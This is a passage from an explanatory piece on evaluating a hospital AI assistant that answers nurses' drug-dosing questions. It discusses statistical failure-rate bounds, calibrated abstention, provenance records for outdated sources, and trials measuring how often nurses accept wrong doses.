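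The patients with reduced kidney function are a borderline case. Most of the answers are right, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1.7%. Calibrated abstention, in which the assistant declines to answer when its confidence is too low, can help. Suppose the developer sets the confidence cut-off on separate questions, and the assistant then declines 150 of the 1,000 test questions, including eight of the ten it would have got wrong. Two of the remaining 850 answers are wrong, and the highest plausible failure rate is 0.74%, which meets the limit. If the same cut-off caught 80% of the errors on newborns, 12 of about 850 answers would still be wrong, or 1.4%. Abstention gives users some information about a single answer, beyond the failure rate for that kind of question, but it can't make the assistant safe to trust on a kind of question where it is too often confidently wrong.

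With these rules, the assistant would answer about 97% of the nurses' questions and get roughly 11 in 10,000 of those answers wrong.

Suppose the manufacturer lowers the recommended dose of a drug a week after the test. The assistant gives the old dose with high confidence, because the old page clearly supports it. The evaluation can't reveal this error, since the answer was right when the testers marked it, and the confidence score probably won't either. A provenance record could, because it would show the passage, its date, the kidney test result the assistant used and each step of the calculation. A nurse could then notice that the page was out of date or that the result belonged to another patient. The hospital could also block any answer based on a page the manufacturer had replaced.

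Provenance alone would be a poor substitute for the other two. A record can show where a dose came from without showing how often the assistant picks the wrong row of a table, and a busy nurse may not open the record. The physicians who used CORA read the cited passages and still gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. So the hospital should also run a trial in which nurses use the assistant under normal time pressure, and count the wrong doses they accept and the right ones they reject.
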